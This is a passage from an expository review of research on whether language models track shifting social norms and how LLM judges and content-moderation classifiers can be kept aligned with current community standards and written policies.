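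The evidence that models understate change is stronger. In the ten countries where the surveys showed a clear direction of change, every model's 95% interval for the share of that change it captured was below 100%. But in four countries that had hardly changed, all the models estimated more change than the surveys found.

Because most countries moved in the same direction, a model could get the direction right by predicting that every society becomes more secular and tolerant. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's estimated change between consecutive survey waves matched the actual change in that period better than the changes in the country's other periods. Gemini's estimates did under every version of the test. Qwen's estimates captured the most change but showed no sign of reflecting when it occurred.

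Six countries had clearly reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Testing four models on each gave 24 cases. Daryani and colleagues counted a case as a success if the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance before and after the turn. Only four cases passed: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. For Zimbabwe, Claude turned by 150 degrees, close to the true 146, but covered only 19% of the distance.

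Seven of the 24 cases had a sharp enough turn if distance is ignored. Two steps in random directions would produce such a turn a third of the time, or in eight of 24 cases, so these seven are little evidence that the models have learned when the countries reversed.

Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt changed each model's average error by less than 0.01 units. This is a fairly weak test, as Daryani and colleagues acknowledge, because a prompt without a year already suggests the recent past.

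### Individual questions instead of a map

Saha and colleagues included older years in a larger test of six models. It covers 10,360 pairs of results, each for the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year. They measured change using the share of people who chose each answer or one earlier on the scale. For a question with K answers:

change = (sum of the absolute differences between these cumulative shares) / (K − 1)

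In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who thought army rule "very good" rose from 1.0% in 1996 to 13.1% in 2018. The share choosing one of the two favourable answers rose from 6.8% to 39.0%, and the share choosing anything but "very bad" rose from 29.9% to 61.1%. The average of these three increases is (0.121 + 0.322 + 0.312)/3 = 0.25, which Saha and colleagues class as a very strong change. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a model that predicted only the most common answer would have looked right both times.

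For 80% to 87% of the pairs with at least moderate change, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's survey, so adding the year did little to separate the past from the present. Naming a year made predictions worse about as often as better, except when change was very strong. In those cases, naming the earlier year helped all six models on average. This suggests that models have some information about the past that they can use when given a date, at least when attitudes have changed a great deal.

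When the prompt gave no year, the latest survey was the closest match for 46% to 48% of questions. For comparison, random choice would pick the latest survey 50% of the time for a question with two surveys and 33% of the time for a question with three.

### Why another study found the best match with the newest survey

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with waves 5 to 7 of the same survey, using 75 questions that all three waves had asked. On average, both models' answers were closest to wave 7. This seems to contradict Daryani and colleagues, but an average over countries can favour the newest survey even when most individual countries match an older one better:

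| | Distance from the newest survey | Distance from an older survey |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Country B | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Country C | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Daryani and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data. On average, all four models were closest to the newest wave, although Claude and GPT were closest to an older wave in most countries.

The two studies also tested different things. Liu and colleagues compared a model's general answers, rather than its estimates for a named country, with surveys from countries whose opinions it already matched well. If those countries were becoming more liberal, a model with liberal answers would match their newest survey best even if it had no information about when attitudes changed.

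High agreement with a single survey can also hide errors about change. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on moral topics in 64 countries and found a correlation of about 0.90 between the best models' scores and the World Values Survey. If acceptance of some behaviour is 20% in one country and 80% in another, a model that misses a five-point change in each will still rank the countries correctly, so its correlation barely falls.

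### Norms in online communities

National surveys that are five or more years apart are of little use for a comment site whose norms can change within months. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, measured norms in 13 communities on the discussion site Reddit from 2019 to 2023. Their method estimates how a community would react to different versions of the same comment:

1. A language model rewrites a comment in five ways that vary one quality, such as how supportive it is.
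2. A classifier scores how strongly each version shows that quality.
3. A second model, trained on the community's past votes, predicts how many more upvotes than downvotes each version would get.

The difference between the versions' predicted votes shows how much the community values the quality, with the topic and time of the post held constant. The vote model correctly picked the higher-scoring of two real comments only about 74% of the time.

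In the communities for US Republicans and Democrats, approval of humorous and supportive comments rose steeply around the 2020 presidential election and then declined until 2023. Surveys in early 2020 and 2023 could have missed much of this rise and fall. In 2021, dissatisfied members of the investing forum r/wallstreetbets founded r/wallstreetbetsnew, whose norms soon became more supportive and less humorous than the original's.

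These norms about tone changed much faster than the British attitudes to same-sex relations, though the two kinds of measurement have no common scale. Membership of an online community can change quickly, and Park and colleagues' community averages don't separate new members from old members who changed their minds. Some of the shifts could therefore come from membership turnover, the equivalent of cohort replacement.

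People also adjust their behaviour to the community they are in. Users of r/wallstreetbets wrote more politely and joked less when they commented in r/stocks. A judge therefore needs the norms of the particular community, because even a perfect record of its members' behaviour elsewhere could be misleading.

Park and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which norms would change after 2021. Norms changed more where approval or disapproval was strong but members disagreed with each other. These two factors explained only 9% to 28% of the variation, so moderators can use them to decide where to look but still need new measurements.

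### Predicting answers and applying norms

In all the survey tests, models predict what a population would say, whereas a judge has to decide whether a particular reply or comment is acceptable under that population's norms. A model could correctly estimate that 60% of a site's users consider a jibe abusive and still allow it when moderating. The survey answers are also personal opinions, not the shared expectations that *Cultural Compass* (2026) counts as norms.

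*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that AI models estimated Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour better than most individual Americans did. Models predict differences between countries less well. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did.

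Eriksson and colleagues also ran a test closer to judgement, asking the models directly how appropriate the behaviour in 30 of the situations was in a given society, instead of asking for the average survey answer. The models again understated the differences between societies. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, which could be a problem for a judge whose prompt doesn't specify a community.

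*Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) tested this more directly by using Llama 3 to judge whether replies followed the norms of online health communities, such as using coded language. The prompts defined each norm and gave examples. Measured against expert-reviewed labels, precision, recall and F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, on only 50 posts per norm. A model can thus apply some norms fairly well when a person explains them. But the human labellers used the same definitions, so the test doesn't show whether those definitions matched what the communities currently expected.

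Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether models could work out norms for themselves. A newcomer, run by a small Gemma model, joined a group of AI agents that shared their reasoning about exam questions only with those who followed a hidden rule. The researchers invented 48 rules, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", so that the models could not have learned them in training. The newcomer could not learn the rules from past discussions alone, even when run by a much stronger model. A separate step to infer the rule and edit the reply helped, but results varied widely between rules and models.

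The models also mistook habits for rules. In one case, the group required only a certain symbol, but its members also tended to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The model inferred a rule that included all four. A comment filter that made the same mistake could penalise people for not writing like the regulars. The models kept copying habits even when the researchers penalised copying, although they copied less under methods that used information about which replies the group had rejected.

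Enforcing a norm involves another judgement, since people often let a violation pass. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' predictions with people's reports of how they would react to violations, and found that the models overpredicted gossip and confrontation. Open models also rated the violations as more wrong than people did, while Claude rated them as less wrong.

Even accurate predictions don't determine which verdict a judge should give. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts criticism of Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly by educated Americans. Critics objected that its developers presented it as a future source of moral judgement, not just a description of what those people thought.

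None of these experiments changes a community's norm partway through. To test directly whether a judge adapts to such a change, researchers could collect new labels for the same comments after a norm had changed, then check whether the judge's verdicts changed on the affected comments and stayed the same on the rest.

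## Ways to keep evaluators in step with current norms

When a standard changes, an evaluator's owner has to find out which verdicts should change, update the evaluator, and check that its other verdicts have stayed the same. Pinterest and Netflix have published accounts of how they do this. Pinterest starts from a change in its written policy, and Netflix starts from a weekly sample of human ratings.

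### Relabelling old cases under a new policy

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses both people and LLMs to decide whether posts break its content rules. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks these decisions against a "golden set" of posts labelled by trained specialists. Each label is tied to a version of the policy that nobody can alter.

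When the policy changes, the specialists relabel the existing set under the new rules. Comparing the old and new labels shows what the change means in practice before anyone edits a moderation prompt. For the 1,000 comments in the earlier example, a policy that newly bans the jibe would produce this table:

| Old label | Now abusive | Now acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 0 |
| Acceptable | 50 | 850 |

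Pinterest then scores every human team and LLM prompt against the new labels only. The overall score can hide lost accuracy on rules that have not changed, though Tian and colleagues argue that it is enough to reveal such losses. Suppose the old prompt caught none of the 50 newly banned jibes, while a new one catches 45 of them but makes 30 extra mistakes on the other 950 comments. Overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points despite the extra mistakes. Scoring the comments whose labels changed separately from the rest would reveal those mistakes.

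The golden set also needs new content. For each candidate post, a model estimates how likely the set is to already include a similar one, and the specialists prioritize posts with low estimates. This is a good way to find new slang but not the jibe, so relabelling is still necessary.

Pinterest also uses an LLM to estimate how much content on the site breaks the rules. The LLM replaced a majority vote of three people, which made this labelling more than 30 times cheaper. Pinterest regularly tests the LLM on newly added posts to see whether it still works on current content, and reruns the same LLM and prompt on a fixed version of the test set to detect software faults or changes in the LLM's behaviour. But Tian and colleagues don't compare the whole procedure with a simpler one, so their results don't show how much the relabelling and checks improve Pinterest's decisions.

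### A weekly sample of human ratings

Netflix tested short explanations for its recommendations, for example that a film is a holiday romance much like one the viewer has already watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the LLM judges that check these explanations, one for each of three required criteria. If a judge rejects an explanation, the LLM that wrote it receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times.

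During the tests, people rated about 300 explanations a week. The sample included explanations that had passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, and it favoured newer titles. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became the reference label. On each measure, such as the share of bad explanations rejected, the judge had to meet this condition:

judge's score ≥ raters' mean score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

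If three raters score 96%, 92% and 88% against the majority verdict, the mean is 92% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must score at least 84%, two standard deviations below the mean. In a harder week, the raters might score 95%, 85% and 75%, and the judge would need only 65%.

Kong and colleagues intended the check to be more lenient when raters disagree, so that the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. But raters may also disagree because a norm is changing and only some of them have adopted the new standard. The check would then become more lenient just when the judge is most likely to be going out of date. A team that uses this check should therefore treat growing disagreement between raters as a warning.

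If the judge falls below the band, either on the whole sample or on new titles alone, a prompt optimiser revises its scoring instructions. A person reviews the revision before release, and the team keeps the old version so that it can roll back. The judge stayed within the band throughout the five-week online test, so its instructions were never revised during that period. The test compared viewers who saw explanations with viewers who saw none, and found a 0.3% increase in sessions where people found something to play. That result is therefore no evidence for or against the updating process.

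The weekly ratings also revealed problems that hardly affected the agreement scores. For instance, some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow. This keeps the raters and judges consistent with each other, but it also means that the ratings mainly measure whether a judge follows the guidelines. Viewers could come to disagree with both the raters and the judges.

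A study at Amazon did compare updating with not updating. Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, had people review a sample of search ads. A second LLM then used their disagreements with an LLM judge to rewrite the judge's prompt. In a simulation on past human reviews, the judge's accuracy depended on how they chose the sample:

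| Ads used for the update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 68.4% |
| Random sample | 70.7% |
| Ads the judge was least sure about | 72.7% |
| Deliberately varied sample | 66.9% |

Every error rate that Liu and colleagues report for these prompts is a multiple of 1/174, which suggests a test set of 174 ads. With a set that small, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The simulation didn't include a known change in standards, so it tested whether the method improves a prompt rather than whether it follows drift. Accuracy was 52% when the LLM proposed the cut-off scores for accepting an ad and 67% to 71% when experts chose them. This is the clearest result, and it supports keeping a human review before release.

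### How many weeks of ratings to pool

A team that collects new ratings every week has to decide how many weeks of ratings to combine. Suppose 300 randomly chosen users a week say whether a certain kind of comment is acceptable. About 50% say yes, and this share is moving by 0.25 percentage points a week, close to the pace at which voters on Chatbot Arena became more likely to reject both answers.

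The earlier formula for sliding windows, which adds the squared lag to the sampling variance, gives the expected squared error of an average over the last k weeks:

(0.0025k/2)² + 0.25/(300k)

The table gives the square roots of the two terms and of their sum, in percentage points.

| Weeks pooled | Error from lag | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
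| 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The squared error is smallest at k = [2 × 0.25 / (300 × 0.0025²)]^(1/3), or about 6.4 weeks. Any window from four to ten weeks keeps the total error below 1.6 points, so a team doesn't need to find the exact minimum. The error is larger if the window is as short as a week, because so few ratings give a noisy estimate, or as long as half a year, because many of the ratings are out of date.

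British acceptance of same-sex relations rose on average about a tenth as fast as the share in this example, and at that pace the best window would be about 30 weeks. Sudden changes are a problem for any fixed window. If a news event moved acceptance by 12 points overnight, a six-week average would show only 2 points of the change after a week. An adaptive window such as ADWIN's would help in such cases.

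### Classifiers that read a written policy

New labels show that a standard has changed, but an ordinary classifier needs retraining before it can apply the new standard. Some newer models avoid retraining by taking the policy as input each time they classify something. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models, a site supplies its policy along with a comment, and the model reasons about the policy before returning a label. To ban the jibe, the site would add a sentence to the policy.

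In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model was 46.3% accurate when it had to apply several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking. These figures look low because an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policy-reading models when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier and can accept slower answers. It notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than these models. Because reasoning about every comment takes a lot of computation, OpenAI itself uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what a similar internal model should assess. Outdated labels can still cause errors in this setup.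 If the fast classifier learned from them that a jibe is harmless, the policy-reading model may never receive it.

Later models extend the approach. *SingGuard* (2026) applies a supplied policy to images as well as text, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that can either answer at once or explain its reasoning first. But a model trained on one fixed set of safety categories may not adapt well to another. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety model, the policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.24 on 1,000 random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from.

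Majumdar and colleagues also compared written policies with past moderation decisions as guides. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples of each kind of violation. Only about 27 of the posts were unsafe, too few to show which guide is better. But the examples cost nearly three times as much to process as the policy, and they made an open model more than six times slower.

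This experiment used a single version of the policy, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether models respond correctly to an edited one. A direct test would give a model the old and new versions of a policy and check whether its verdicts changed only on the affected posts. Even a model that passed would miss a change in users' norms until someone edited the policy.

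### Learning from recent decisions and sanctions

Examples can convey a norm that nobody has written down. For each new comment, a retrieval system finds the most similar comments that moderators have recently judged and adds them, with their verdicts, to the judge's prompt. After moderators have labelled a few jibes as abusive, the judge can follow those decisions without retraining. The system has to remove older decisions or mark them with their dates, because otherwise the judge may see several identical jibes labelled "acceptable".

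In Majumdar and colleagues' experiment, retrieving similar posts as examples worked worse than using the same typical examples every time, because the models flagged too many posts. This may be because the prompt included ten similar posts for each type of violation, about 90 in all, but only ten safe posts, which were not chosen for their similarity. A harmless post would therefore appear beside many similar violations but few similar safe posts. Retrieving similar posts of both kinds would be a fairer test, as would limiting the search to recent decisions.

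People's reactions when someone breaks a norm are another source of information. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, using simulated players in a berry-growing game. Berries grow faster if most are the same colour, but half the players prefer red and half prefer green. Players can punish each other with a "zap". Each player trains a classifier to predict what the group punishes, using every zap in the group and every chance to zap that a player passed up. The player then gets a bonus for zaps that match the prediction and a penalty for those that don't.

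Groups with these classifiers were more likely to agree on a colour, and they earned more. But some groups settled on blue, which no player preferred, because early chance patterns of planting and punishment reinforced themselves. Reports and downvotes on a comment site could have a similar effect. If a few early reports train the filter to penalize a harmless phrase, users may come to treat the phrase as forbidden.

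In a second game, where players had to clean up pollution, Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers partway through, because otherwise the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One explanation they suggest is that once players stopped doing something, the classifiers received no more examples of it and forgot that the group punished it. A filter that deletes abuse before anyone can report it has the same problem. Freezing the filter would prevent forgetting but also stop it from adapting to later changes. A site could instead keep training the filter and send moderators a small random sample of the deleted comments to label.

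A lack of reports is also harder to interpret on a real site. The simulated players count every passed-up chance to zap as approval, but many people who dislike a comment scroll past it. Reports per view are therefore a better measure than reports alone, and the site still needs direct ratings to find out what the majority who don't report think.

### Who is sampled and who can distort the sample

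Suppose a jibe targets a group that makes up 10% of a site's users. In that group, 80% consider it abusive, compared with 40% of everyone else. The overall figure is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%, so a filter that follows the majority accepts the jibe even though 80% of the group it targets consider it abusive. Reporting the two groups separately would at least show this to whoever sets the rule.

A small group's views are also harder to track over time. With 300 ratings a week, about 30 would come from this group. If its views moved at the same pace as in the window example, the best window would be about 14 weeks instead of 6, and the total error would be 3 points instead of 1.4. The site could recruit more raters from the group and give each one less weight in the overall average.

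A change in who responds can look like a change in norms. If the targeted group grew from 10% to 30% of the raters, the overall figure would rise from 44% to 52% even if nobody changed their mind. The team should therefore weight each week's sample to match the same population, and change the weights only when that population changes.

Some researchers propose using LLMs in place of human raters. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) had eight models play members of the public in three studies of legal judgement. The models generally reproduced which factors mattered to people, but were less reliable about how much each factor mattered. Arbel also warns that models' answers lean towards common views and may misrepresent minorities, and recommends consulting the affected communities directly. A simulated panel may help in choosing questions, but it can't provide independent evidence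 that norms have changed since the models were trained.

Open votes are vulnerable to coordinated campaigns. Arbel describes public consultations by US agencies that received millions of comments, many of them fake or manipulated. Suppose 300 users of a site vote on a jibe and 60% call it abusive. If an organised group adds 100 votes for "acceptable", the share falls to 180/400, or 45%, which reverses the result. If the site instead invited 300 accounts at random from 100,000, a group with 100 of them would cast 0.3 votes on average. Random invitations don't stop someone who can create thousands of accounts, so the site would also have to limit the sample to established users.

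Raters may also be influenced by the AI judge they are supposed to check. Suppose they would accept 70% of comments on their own, but they first see the verdicts of a judge that accepts 50%. If this moves them 40% of the way towards the judge, they accept 62%, so the measured gap is 12 points when the true gap is 20. A judge updated to match these ratings accepts 62%, and if the raters see its verdicts next time, they accept 66.8%. The judge approaches the raters' real standard, but more slowly than the measured gaps suggest. Hiding the verdicts until raters have rated the comments avoids this problem.

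Hiding verdicts does not help if everyday use of AI changes what people believe. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2024) argues that models learn current values from people and then reinforce them in users, which could prolong mistaken beliefs. New ratings would then show that the judge and the public agree, but not how much of that agreement the AI produced.

### Which standard should an evaluator follow?

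An operator can use better sampling to find out what people currently think, but not to decide whether the evaluator should follow those views. The main options for what it should follow are current majority norms, a written policy that changes only when someone decides to change it, and longer trends in moral beliefs.

The case for majority norms is that people should be judged by standards they recognise. Arbel applies a version of this argument to the "reasonable person", a legal standard based on how such a person would likely behave or understand something. Judges often have to guess what ordinary people think, although their education and profession set them apart. Arbel argues that law works better and has more legitimacy when ordinary people can understand it, and that evidence of their views would force judges to be open about departing from those views.

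If an AI model supplies that evidence, its answers reflect past majorities instead of the present one, because its training data end at some date. Arbel calls this "democratic lag." The suggested remedies are to record the training cutoff date, retrain regularly and avoid using models where attitudes are changing quickly. Survey tests show that models are unreliable about how attitudes change, but they don't establish a typical delay in years. Knowing the cutoff date therefore gives a court reason to be careful, but not enough information to decide how far to adjust the model's answer.

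The standard objection to relying on the majority view is that common practice can be wrong. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that neglecting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. Arbel accepts that this objection applies to some questions and not others. Whether an advertisement misleads ordinary consumers depends on what people think, but whether a precaution is worth its cost does not. The same distinction applies to an evaluator that grades a shop's chatbot. Customers' current views should decide whether the chatbot is too chatty, but not whether it describes the refund rules correctly.

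Supporters of a written policy can point out that people can read in advance what it forbids. It changes only when someone with the authority to do so changes it, and that person can be held responsible. It can also protect a minority from the majority, and a voting campaign can't rewrite it overnight. With fixed versions like Pinterest's, a moderator can judge a January comment by January's rules even after the policy has changed.

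However, no policy covers every case. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) compare instructions for AI to incomplete contracts, which people interpret using social norms. Even a simple rule against "harmful bias" depends on what counts as harmful in a given context. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two models with the same policy often disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe. When two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements, they agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases. Clearer rules would reduce the problem, but moderators would still need to know current norms to apply words like "rude".

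Qiu and colleagues object to both approaches because an entire society can be wrong. They give the abolition of slavery as an example of moral progress. Before abolition, an evaluator that matched majority opinion or followed the law would have approved of slavery. They therefore want AI systems to learn how moral beliefs have improved and to anticipate further improvement.

ProgressGym is a set of tools for testing this idea. Qiu and colleagues trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of that time. They describe each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to moral questions. In all three of the tests below, each step represents a century:

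- PG-Follow measures how closely an AI system's values match those of the current century's model.
- PG-Predict gives more credit for matching the values of later centuries.
- PG-Coevolve also lets the AI system influence the simulated people, by training their model on its outputs, and measures whether their values move towards those of later centuries.

The last two tests treat later values as better by definition, so a system would earn as much credit for predicting a moral decline as for predicting an improvement. Real trends can also reverse, as six countries' values did in the World Values Survey. The historical models are imperfect stand-ins because they started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and almost all of the added documents are in English. A step of a century is also far too long to help a comment site.

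Even an accurate forecast of future norms would not settle whether operators have the authority to enforce them now. A filter that punished people today for breaking a norm predicted for 2050 would give them no notice and no say. Qiu and colleagues' argument is more convincing as a reason not to treat today's majority as the final authority. An operator could use a predicted change to start a debate about the policy without changing current verdicts.

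A comment site can reasonably enforce its written policy and use samples of current opinion to decide when to review it. This requires asking raters separately whether a comment breaks the policy and whether the site should allow it. If the filter allows a jibe that nearly all raters say is within the rules but 60% want removed, the filter is applying the policy correctly, but the policy differs from what users want. The site can then change the rule or explain why it is keeping it.
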